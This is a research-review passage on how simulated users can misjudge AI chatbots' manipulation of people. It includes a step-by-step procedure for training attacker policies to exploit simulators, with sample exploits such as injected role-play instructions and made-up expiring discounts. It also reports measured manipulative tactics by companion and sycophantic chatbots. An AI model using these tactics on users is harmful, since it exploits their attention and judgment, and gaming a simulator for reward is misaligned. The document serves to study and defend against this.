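
### Telling an artifact from a rare human response

Suppose a chatbot learns to tell customers that it will be lonely if they leave, and 2% of simulated customers stay for that reason. A few real customers who are lonely might stay too, even though most people would find the plea absurd, so researchers can't dismiss the result just because it looks strange.

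Researchers can first check whether the simulated customer responds to the content of the plea. If the customer is just as likely to stay when the chatbot says it will be purple if the customer leaves, the plea's content is probably not the cause. Researchers can also ask about things the conversation can't have changed, such as past plastic use, to see whether the customer changes its answers to please the chatbot. Finally, they can reword the simulator's instructions, because an effect that depends on their exact wording is unlikely to come from a stable human trait.

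Trying a second simulator is less conclusive. If the plea fails on the second simulator, the first may have a quirk, or the second may lack a weakness that some people have. If it works on both, they may share an error.

Another test is whether the policy can predict what the simulator prefers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model looks for plans that exploit systems of rules, and a simulator works out what each plan achieves. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans, each with one plan that had scored points and one that had not, and asked which plan the simulator would prefer. The model could not reliably tell, which the researchers take as evidence that it had not simply learned the simulator's preferences. But training can make a model use a rewarded phrase more often even if the model can't predict the reward when asked.

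The researchers also had people check the simulator's readings of 64 plans. Two reviewers checked each reading, and they judged the readings reasonable 90% of the time. Reviewers could similarly read conversations and mark reactions that no person would have. They would find obvious glitches, but they might also reject a rare human reaction because they had never seen it.

Finding out which simulated users produce the effect helps most. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* for a chatbot trained on the reactions of simulated users from RLVER. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of these users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the chatbot 500 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong.

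The original model told 34% of these posters that they were not at fault. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed this figure, but each 10-point increase in their share of the training users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The chatbot had no information about which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone. In the runs with larger shares of validation-seekers, the percentage of posters it cleared rose by an average of 11 points even among those who asked for honesty, compared with 13 points among those who made no request.

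To judge how realistic these simulated users are, researchers can investigate how many real users want validation and reward a chatbot for it. About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users do, but that figure comes from a set of 500 profiles, not from the public. If the true share were 5% and the relationship stayed the same, the increase would be about 2 points. Wanting validation is a familiar human trait, so the simulated reaction is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether training on real users would have the same result.

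A small experiment with ordinary participants can't show whether a rare response is real. If one person in 50 is susceptible to the lonely chatbot's plea, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of including no such person. Researchers would need 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and that person's decision to stay wouldn't show that the plea caused it. A larger study would include more such people, but their response could still be hard to see in the average.

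Once researchers know which simulated customers give in, they can look for real people with the same trait. A study of lonely customers would need far fewer participants than a study of all customers, but researchers would be testing the plea on the people it is most likely to harm.

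## Weaknesses that people have and simulated users lack

As with the twenty cancellation questions, searching a simulator more thoroughly does not reveal a weakness that the simulated user lacks. Let f be the facts a message conveys, g everything else about it, such as its tone, timing and length, and s(f, g) its simulated effect. If the simulated user responds only to facts, then s(f, g) = s(f, g′) for any g and g′, so trying more values of g with the same facts always gives the same score.

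*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) shows how much less effective a search can be when it uses the wrong model of a person. Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner choosing between two buttons 100 times. A Q-learner is a standard model of learning that keeps a running estimate of each button's reward and usually picks the button with the higher estimate. A designer decides in advance when each button will give a reward, with exactly 25 rewards on each, and tries to make the learner prefer one button. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ reward schedules fit these rules.

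A schedule optimized for a Q-learner made it choose the target button 64% of the time. A schedule optimized for a different model of choice produced only 53%, less than the 55% from simply putting the target button's rewards first and the other button's last. With schedules that adapted to each choice, the figures were 70% and 52%. Both searches could have found the better schedules, but the wrong model did not give them the highest scores.

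### An attraction to patterns

In the Choice Engineering Competition, research teams used the same game to try to steer real people. The organizers recruited 3,521 people online and assigned each to one team's algorithm or fixed schedule. Participants made 100 choices, earned one cent per reward and tried to collect as many rewards as they could. They did not know that both buttons had 25 rewards, or that the teams wanted them to favor one.

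*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most effective entry, an algorithm called RaCaS, which was based on the premise that people like regularity for its own sake. RaCaS first rewarded every second choice of the target button, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, so that people could work out the pattern and follow it as it changed. If someone tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. RaCaS hid the other button's rewards by placing them at moments when it predicted people would choose the target, and placed the rest at the end.

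The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target button 69.8% of the time. They collected about 25 rewards each, no more than they could expect from choosing at random, so they gained nothing from this preference. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 on average.

A Q-learner has no preference for patterns. Its estimates depend on how much reward each button has given and how recently, so a search against Q-learners would not favor RaCaS for its regularity. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, traces the idea to informal tests with people rather than a search against a model. The designers noticed the weakness when colleagues kept remarking that they had figured out the logic.

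The attraction to patterns may not explain the whole effect. People who seldom tried the other button missed most of its rewards, so it seemed less rewarding than it was, and a Q-learner would respond to that too. Adaptive schedules pushed simulated Q-learners, which have no attraction to patterns, to 70%, so the size of the effect is weak evidence that this attraction caused it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also could not separate a liking for patterns from a wish for control or a dislike of risk. A stricter test would compare schedules that differ in regularity but reward people equally.

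*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) used the competition to compare mathematical models with psychological principles. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* summarizes the finding as evidence that models can influence people's choices more effectively than intuition. A model can therefore capture some susceptibilities well enough to exploit them and still lack others.

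### A rational program and real people

A designer can also build a simulated user that is immune to most kinds of influence. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this on purpose in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, to test whether o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could plan what to say by working out what someone else knows and wants.

In each game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target is missing four and at first prefers C. Learning two particular facts would make A the target's best choice, but learning all four would make B the best. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hold back others.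 Revealing facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in some games, and has to ask or guess in the others.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its values and the facts it had. GPT-4o sorted each incoming message by whether it revealed a fact or asked about the target's information or values. Nothing else in the message could change the program's choice, so charm, pressure and clever framing had no effect. The program answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked.

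In the second experiment, people took over the target's role. The researchers assigned them values and paid them a bonus of $1 whenever they chose the best proposal. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey. The success rates were:

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | Human persuaders, hidden | Human persuaders, shown |
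|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Across the hidden and shown games combined, o3 succeeded 58% of the time in the second experiment and 66% in the third, compared with 35% and 45% for human persuaders.

Researchers who had tested o3 only against the program, with the program's mind hidden, would have concluded that o3 was a much worse persuader than people. With real targets, o3 did clearly better than the human persuaders when it could see the target's mind. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 did at least as well, though its lead could be due to chance.

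It managed this without first finding out much about the target. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 0.4 times per game and revealed 4.4 facts. Revealing that many facts often fails against the program, because the extra facts can lead it to choose B. A chatbot trained against the program would probably learn to ask more and reveal less, moving away from a style that works on people.

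Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen if given the same facts as the human targets. In the second experiment, o3 persuaded people in 58% of games, but the same facts would have persuaded the program in only about 9%. In the third, the rates were 66% and 12%. Similar success rates can hide this difference. When o3 could see the target's mind, it succeeded 65% of the time with the program and 66% with people who had assigned values. But the facts it gave those people would have persuaded the program only 17% of the time.

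In the second experiment, people chose no worse than the program would have, which suggests they were not gullible. They made the same choice 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice. People may instead have gone along with the persuader because they lost nothing by doing so, which is closer to cooperation than to susceptibility.

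Manipulation was more possible in the third experiment, because a persuader could change what the target wanted. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. But an argument like this does not necessarily bypass anyone's reasoning, and the survey may have measured some people's values incorrectly. The researchers also discarded more than half of the games in both experiments with people, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their values. The 94% comes from only 18 games. The study is good evidence that a simulator can miss a large effect on people, but weaker evidence that the effect was manipulation.

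### Simulated people who are too rational

Language models often simulate people as more rational than they really are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used records of people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. They judged rationality by expected value, the average payoff if someone took the same gamble many times. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so by that standard it is better than a certain $5, although a cautious person might take the $5.

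When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o was almost as rational when told to make the choices itself, at 0.90. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were less rational but matched people less well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

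People make a similar mistake about each other. When they infer what someone wants from that person's choices, they tend to assume the choices were sensible. In one such task, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. An overly rational simulated user may therefore seem realistic to human reviewers. They might see nothing odd about a customer who always ignores bad reasons to stay, though they would probably notice one who agrees to everything.

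Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later work found similar results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) studies language models that play particular people. The twins displayed more knowledge than the people they played and showed neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect. The attraction effect makes an option more popular when a slightly worse version of it is also offered, and the compromise effect draws people to the middle of a range. Suppose a chatbot offers a yearly plan for $100 and a monthly one for $10, then adds a second yearly plan that costs $110 and includes less. Some real customers will find the $100 plan more appealing. If the simulated customer ignores the extra plan, training won't reward the chatbot for adding it.

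*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that such twins behave more like Homo economicus, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, than like human decision-makers. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading models played repeated rock-paper-scissors with more sophisticated strategies than people did. Using a weaker model is not a simple fix, because its mistakes may not be the ones people make. The smaller GPT OSS 120B played worse than people, and its play worsened as the game went on.

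*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) treats a human decision as a rational baseline plus a deviation, δ, and argues that language models compute only the baseline. If so, models can reliably stand in for people only where δ is small. A tactic that works entirely through δ would have no effect on a simulated user, however strongly it moved people. Many manipulative tactics exploit such deviations, so simulated users would be least reliable for studying manipulation, which is where researchers most need them.

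But this can't be the whole explanation, because simulated users also give in to messages that don't persuade people. The same simulated customer may ignore a decoy plan and then agree to stay because the chatbot asked politely. Chen and colleagues found that, even within one task, models gave too much weight to credibility and too little to emotional appeals.

### What simulated users usually leave out

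A simulated user normally has nothing else to do when a conversation ends, so it is a poor subject for testing tactics that keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied such tactics in companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship or romance. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with each of six apps and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies. A simulated user was adequate because the researchers only counted how often the apps used these tactics and did not measure whether they worked.

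To measure that, they had 1,161 people talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. After a neutral farewell, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral farewell did.

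People stayed because they were curious about the promise of one more thing, or because the manipulative replies made them angry enough to write back, often briefly. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had answered a manipulative reply, about 75% of the people said again that they were leaving, and 43% responded politely. A language model could imitate the politeness, but delaying a simulated user means little because it had no wish to leave.

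The experiment provides less evidence about attachment, because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The plea "I exist solely for you" had the weakest effect of the five tactics, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes, but neither is long enough to form a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief after the app removed its erotic role-play, which suggests that long-term users can become strongly attached. People who have just met a chatbot lack that attachment, as simulated users do.

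Simulated users can share people's liking for flattery. The simulated twins in the study by Kirk and colleagues favored sycophantic chatbots about as much as people did. But simulators often leave out how flattery affects the person's life. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed a real conflict they had with someone they knew. Those who talked with the sycophantic AI came away about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. In the hypothetical conflicts, the difference was 28%. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, for 2,405 participants in all, and again finds that a single conversation can reduce people's willingness to make amends.

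If a simulated user returns only a rating, researchers can see that flattery raises the score, but they cannot see that users have stopped apologizing. Asking the simulated user about the conflict would help only if its answer changed the way a person's would. The effect on people held across the personality traits and attitudes that the preprint examined, so it does not seem limited to an unusually vulnerable group.

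Fatigue is harder to simulate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* points out that the twins answer without bodily stakes, motivational pressure or the effort of thinking in real time. A simulated customer does not find the twentieth cancellation question more tiring than the first, though it can be instructed to act tired. The nearest evidence concerns mental load (how much someone has to keep in mind at once), which can change how strongly a bias affects people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told simply to act like humans mostly failed to reproduce these changes. Fatigue differs from mental load because it builds up over time, but a simulator that reacts wrongly to a demanding conversation may also react wrongly to a long one.

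Simulated users and short experiments can both fail to reveal slow changes in people. Suppose each chat with a companion makes someone 0.2 points more dependent on it, on a 100-point scale. Researchers would hardly notice this after one chat, but daily chats would add up to about 11 points in eight weeks. A simulated user that starts every conversation from the same description never gets beyond the first 0.2 points. Giving it a record of earlier chats would help only if the record changed its attitudes the way experience changes a person's. The experiments by De Freitas and Cheng and their colleagues lasted one session each, so they don't show how large such gradual effects are in people.

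### Can language models pick up human weaknesses from text?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they may have absorbed human weaknesses that nobody programmed into them, and there is good evidence that they have absorbed some. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) cites work in which models reproduced classic experiments, including the ultimatum game, where people often reject an unfair offer even though this loses them money. It also cites large tests in which models showed the same overall patterns of bias as people, such as anchoring, the tendency to make later judgments too close to the first number seen.

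If a simulated customer is prone to anchoring, a chatbot in training can discover that mentioning a high "regular price" makes the real price seem low, and researchers get a correct warning that it could manipulate people this way. Using a Q-learner or the rational program of Moore and colleagues as the customer could not have produced that warning. The method works if the simulated customer responds like a person, even if a different process produces the responses.

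Most of those tests used isolated questions, but the biases can also appear in conversation. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, the models that missed the effects of mental load still reproduced the biases accurately. The researchers caution that models may be matching statistical patterns without the mental processes that produce them in people. Such a simulator could fail when a policy creates new conditions, even if it is accurate under familiar ones.

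Some of the models' responses to load moved closer to people's when the instructions explicitly mentioned the biases. But researchers can only write such instructions for weaknesses they already know about, and they could also test a chatbot directly for tactics that exploit those weaknesses. A search is most valuable for finding tactics that nobody has thought of, but the text that models learn from may contain little about influences that people fail to notice in themselves.

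As models improve, they may come to share some human weaknesses but not others. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. Newer simulated customers might therefore be more realistic in the risks they are willing to take, but still too good at spotting misleading statistics.

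## Stress-testing a user simulator by attacking it

Researchers can look for a simulator's defects before they rely on its results. Training a policy against a simulator tends to find simulated responses that people would not give, so researchers can train one solely to find defects and study what it exploits. This attack can't find weaknesses that people have and the simulator lacks. To look for those, researchers can test the simulator with influences whose effects on people they already know.

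### The attack, step by step

The procedure below combines methods from several fields. The attacker is a policy, usually a language model, that researchers train only to expose the simulator's defects.

1. Freeze the simulator. Researchers fix the model version, its instructions, its temperature and the set of user profiles, because a strategy that works on one version may fail on the next. They also choose a response to aim for, and record how often the simulated users give it to an ordinary chatbot.
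2. Train an attacker to produce the chosen response as often as possible. One training run may settle on a single trick, so researchers repeat the training and stop rewarding tricks they have already found.
3. Collect the winning strategies. Researchers group similar conversations and write down what the attacker does in each group. They then measure every strategy again in new conversations, because scores from the search are exaggerated.
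4. Remove strategies that no person could plausibly respond to, such as nonsense text or instructions addressed to a language model. These strategies go on a list of defects to repair.
5. Replay the rest on simulators that other people have built in other ways, ideally from different models and data.
6. Rank the remaining strategies for testing on people.

In an invented example, an ordinary chatbot keeps 20% of the simulated customers who want to cancel a subscription in each of three simulators. Researchers train attackers to keep more of the customers in simulator A, a role-playing language model. Simulator B is a model fine-tuned on real customer chats, and simulator C is a role-playing model from another developer. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy adds to the 20%. Each figure comes from 1,000 new conversations, so differences of less than about 4 points could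 be chance.

| What the attacker does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends every message with the same random symbols | +70 | not replayed | not replayed |
| Writes that the user in this role-play must accept | +65 | not replayed | not replayed |
| States that the customer has already agreed to stay | +50 | +2 | −1 |
| Repeats the customer's own words | +25 | +20 | +22 |
| Makes up a discount that expires tonight | +18 | +12 | +9 |
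| Says it will be lonely if the customer leaves | +6 | 0 | +8 |

Step 4 removes the first two strategies. The third stays because a person could read and even believe it, but its failure on B and C suggests that it exploits an artifact of A. Researchers would rank it low but keep it on the list, since B and C may lack a weakness that some people have.

Repeating the customer's words works on all three simulators, but this may be an error they share, since the eight models that judged forum arguments also gave too much weight to replies that reused the poster's words. The tactic is nearly harmless, so testing it on people would be easy to justify. The invented discount is more likely to be a real danger, and researchers could test it with a small sum of money and tell participants the truth afterwards.

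The lonely chatbot is the hardest to rank. Its lowest score is zero, so ranking by lowest score would put it near the bottom and might hide a weakness that only some simulators reproduce. Ranking by possible harm would put it near the top, but that harm also makes it risky to test. Researchers could first check whether the extra customers who stay are the ones whose profiles describe them as lonely.

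### Deciding what a person could respond to

The judges in step 4 should consider whether the message could make anyone respond this way, even if most people would not. They should not see the scores, which might make a strange message look more convincing.

Some winning strategies combine a human tactic with a simulator glitch. Suppose a guilt trip followed by a string of symbols adds 40 points, but the guilt trip alone adds 5. The judges should then assess the guilt trip as a 5-point strategy and add the string to the list of defects. If they don't score the guilt trip separately, they might discard a real tactic along with the symbols, or send it to human testing with an inflated score.

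Judges can be wrong even about clean messages. For example, someone who saw only the reward schedule RaCaS produced might have called it meaningless, but it worked on people.

Researchers can estimate how often judges wrongly reject tactics that work on people by mixing in some already known to work. If the judges reject 3 out of 20, their error rate for such tactics is about 15%, although with so few examples it could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Keeping an artifact by mistake does less harm, because a later test on people can correct it.

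### Replaying strategies on other simulators

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan similarly tested attackers trained on one model of a learner on a different model. The LOGIGEN agent performed worse with a second simulated customer, which was a similar clue.

A replay reveals less if the simulators share errors, as language models from different companies can. A simulator fitted only to behavioral records may be worse at conversation but is less likely to have picked up a language model's habits. Even if it can't process messages, researchers can use it to test the timing of an offer or the number of questions.

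### Making two simulators disagree

Researchers can also search directly for messages on which two simulators disagree, then use people's responses to decide between them. The method comes from vision research. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared nine neural networks to find which one recognized handwritten digits most like people do. The networks nearly always agree on ordinary digits, so those digits can't separate them well.

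Golan and colleagues started with an image of random noise and changed it gradually until one network saw a 7 and no 3, while another saw a 3 and no 7. They scored each image by

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.2 to a 7, the score is 0.8. A score of at least 0.75 counted as controversial. At least one of the networks must be wrong about such an image.

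Thirty people then rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits for how likely each digit was to be present. The network that predicted their ratings best had learned what each digit looks like, while most of the others had learned only to label images. When two of the labeling networks disagreed about an image, people often saw no digit in it, which meant both networks were wrong. On the ordinary digits alone, the labeling networks predicted people's ratings better than the overall winner did, so a comparison using only familiar data would have favored the wrong networks.

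In a second experiment, with 60 people and seven networks that recognize objects in small photographs, the best predictor of people's ratings was also a network that had partly learned what the images look like. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any network did.

Later work extended the method to faces and text. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), randomly or systematically chosen pairs of faces could not single out the most human-like of six networks, but controversial pairs could. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) uses pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite orders of likelihood. Some pairs came from existing text, and others from altering natural sentences. Existing text would suit tests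 of user simulators because messages people have actually sent rarely need screening for plausibility.

To use the method on simulated customers, researchers would reward an attacker for messages that make customers stay in simulator A and leave in simulator B. If A predicts that 90% of customers will stay after a certain message and B predicts 10%, a test on ten people would nearly always show which is right, if either is. If about half the people stay, both are wrong. Such a test exposes few people to the message, and researchers can start with harmless messages on which the simulators disagree. But it can't reveal an error that both simulators make. Golan and colleagues note the same problem with images, which can fool two networks in the same way.

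### Finding what a simulator fails to notice

An attack finds things a simulator reacts to too strongly. What it ignores can be shown with a model metamer, which is an image, sound or other input that differs from an original but produces nearly the same activity inside a model. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that recognize objects or spoken words.

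They first recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing a natural image or sound. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. All later stages then matched too, including the network's decision. If the network ignored only differences that don't matter to people, people should recognize the original object or word in the adjusted noise.

Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from ten image networks and asked them to choose among 16 categories. When the metamers were matched to the original images at the networks' last stages, people did little better than guessing, while the networks recognized them as well as the originals. People also struggled with late-stage metamers from two speech networks. Some changes to training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but never as easy as natural images and sounds.

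Other networks' recognition of a network's metamers predicted human recognition fairly well, which suggests that much of the mismatch was specific to each network and further supports the replay step. A network's resistance to adversarial attacks poorly predicted whether people could recognize its metamers, so a simulated customer that has been repaired to resist random symbols may still be insensitive to things that matter to people.

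For simulated customers, the method would look for two messages that affect the simulator the same way but affect people differently. One might state the facts about cancellation once, and the other might state the same facts and repeat a plea five times. If the simulated customer treats them alike and real customers don't, the simulator lacks a human reaction to nagging. Researchers can't adjust words as smoothly as pixels, but they could search real messages for pairs that get the same simulated response. They would then need people to tell them which pairs differ in practice, because many will affect people the same way too.

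### The Centaur probes

Some human limits are so well known that researchers can test a simulator against them without recruiting participants. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur, a language model, on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments to simulate human participants. It predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur had not faced severe tests and that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment.

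One of their probes tested digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after seeing or hearing them once. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists a digit-span task in Centaur's training data. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 without a mistake. It also responded accurately within one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a university lecture that covers the probes, adds that Centaur either kept a list entirely or lost it entirely. The critics also instructed it to have a perfect memory, an instruction no person could follow.

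The digits probably stayed in the text that Centaur was reading, so it could copy them. Simulated customers have the same advantage. Suppose a chatbot quotes $10 a month early in a conversation and $12 sixty messages later, a tactic that relies on the customer forgetting the first price. A simulated customer that can reread the whole conversation may object every time, while many real customers would not notice. Researchers who tested the simulator's memory against human limits would learn that it is likely to underestimate how well this tactic works on real people.

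Centaur's developers have answered only part of the criticism. When other scientists objected that prediction is not understanding, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, at least not "out of the box". He defended it as a benchmark for new theories and planned to train it on a database five times as large. He did not discuss the digits or the reaction times in that article.

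*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of Centaur's developers and others, comes closer to a defense. In it, language models proposed theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to compare them, and revised the theories, with Centaur as the only participant. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories that the search started from. Theories from the same kind of search with real participants reached 0.018, but they had the advantage of being developed on those ten experiments.

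Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be wrong about many things and still be useful, as long as it is right about whatever separates the competing theories. They think the search succeeded because its experiments stayed close to Centaur's training data, and they recommend testing people instead when experiments move away from it. This defense is of little help to researchers who study manipulation, because a policy in training often moves toward tactics that the data doesn't contain.

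### Testing known effects, including none

In the opposite test, researchers give the simulator some influences that are known to work on people and others known to have little or no effect, and check that it responds as people did. For example, the promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, while short messages about climate change had little effect. Testing both kinds lets researchers detect simulated users that give in to everything as well as those that resist everything.

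*CogBattery* (2026) shows why both are necessary, although it tests memory and attention, not persuasion. In one task, participants see a series of items and say whether each matches the one two places before. Both people and the 54 language models were more likely to report a false match when an item was a near miss, so by that measure alone, the models reproduced the human effect. But the models also reported a match for 32.8% of ordinary non-matching items, compared with 7.1% for people.

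The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. Repeating digits backward is harder than repeating them forward for both people and models, but accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points for people and 41.9 for the models. A simulator with this kind of error could correctly predict that a tactic works and still overstate its effect about ninefold. The models were closer to people when participants had to hold back a response. People wrongly responded 21.4% of the time and the models 25.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

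A human study that finds no effect still has a margin of error. Suppose researchers try a tactic on 500 people, leave another 500 alone, and 20% of each group stay. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so a simulator that shows a 3-point effect doesn't contradict the human result. Researchers need large studies to show that an effect is close to zero.

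They also need to let the simulator act on its own. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones and generating a whole series of choices without that person's data. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap without warning after 50 rounds. A model that just repeats the person's last choice can predict most rounds correctly, because people seldom switch, but it does not adapt to the swap when it plays alone.

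Centaur had a milder form of this problem. The choices it had to predict in the task came from a standard model of learning, not from people. It predicted them better than the Llama model it was built on, but when it played alone it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. In another task, with data from people, participants tried the less promising machine more often if they had six choices left instead of one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized model, but when it played alone, it did not show this effect. A simulated customer might likewise predict real customers' next messages well and still behave unlike them over a whole conversation of its own.

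Reproducing famous effects is an easy test for a language model, because its training data may describe them. Reproducing results that appeared after its training, or are still unpublished, is better evidence that it reacts as people do.

A simulator that reproduces all 20 human weaknesses on a list may still lack others, because the list contains only weaknesses that someone has already thought of and measured. For example, a simulated customer that never tires can pass every test if nobody has thought to test whether tedious questions wear customers down. If the list were instead a random sample of all human weaknesses, researchers could be 95% confident that the simulator lacks no more than about 14% of them.

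## Building user simulators that are harder to exploit

Stress tests reveal some of a simulator's defects, and researchers have tried several ways to build simulators with fewer. But a simulator can score better on tests of the simulator itself without becoming more useful for training, so Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant against different simulators and asked people which of the resulting assistants they preferred.

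### Changing only the simulator

All the assistants started as the same Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The simulated user received a summary of what the user wanted and talked with the assistant for up to five rounds. Two other language models then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and this score was the reward. These judges and the training method stayed the same, so differences between the trained assistants came from the simulators or from chance.

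Three of the four simulators role-played a user. One worked from a plain prompt, one began with a real user's opening message, and one had randomly chosen traits such as impatience. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on messages people had written to ChatGPT.

In the user study, each of the 283 participants chose a piece of writing, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five rounds. In every round they picked between two assistants' replies, shown side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

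| Comparison | First assistant preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-playing vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. plain role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained version.

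On WildBench, a test in which the assistant has to continue real conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements for creative writing than the one trained with plain role-playing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that this is because these tasks usually have a correct answer, so less depends on how the assistant deals with the user. If so, a simulator's quality should matter a great deal in research on manipulation, where the outcome depends on the user's reaction.

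### Size and transfer between simulators

Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of WildBench comparisons, respectively. When the simulators role-played with traits instead, the win rate was 61.3% with a 14-billion-parameter model and 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, a difference within the margin of error. Suh and colleagues think that a larger model learns more from fine-tuning on human messages, whereas a larger role-playing model mainly writes more fluently.

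They also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was a second fine-tuned simulator, based on a separate set of conversations. The scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators are easier to serve than others:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with role-playing with traits | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
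|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with traits | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the others in every row, including the rows for role-playing simulators it had not been trained with. The test therefore identified the same assistant that people preferred, at far lower cost than a user study.

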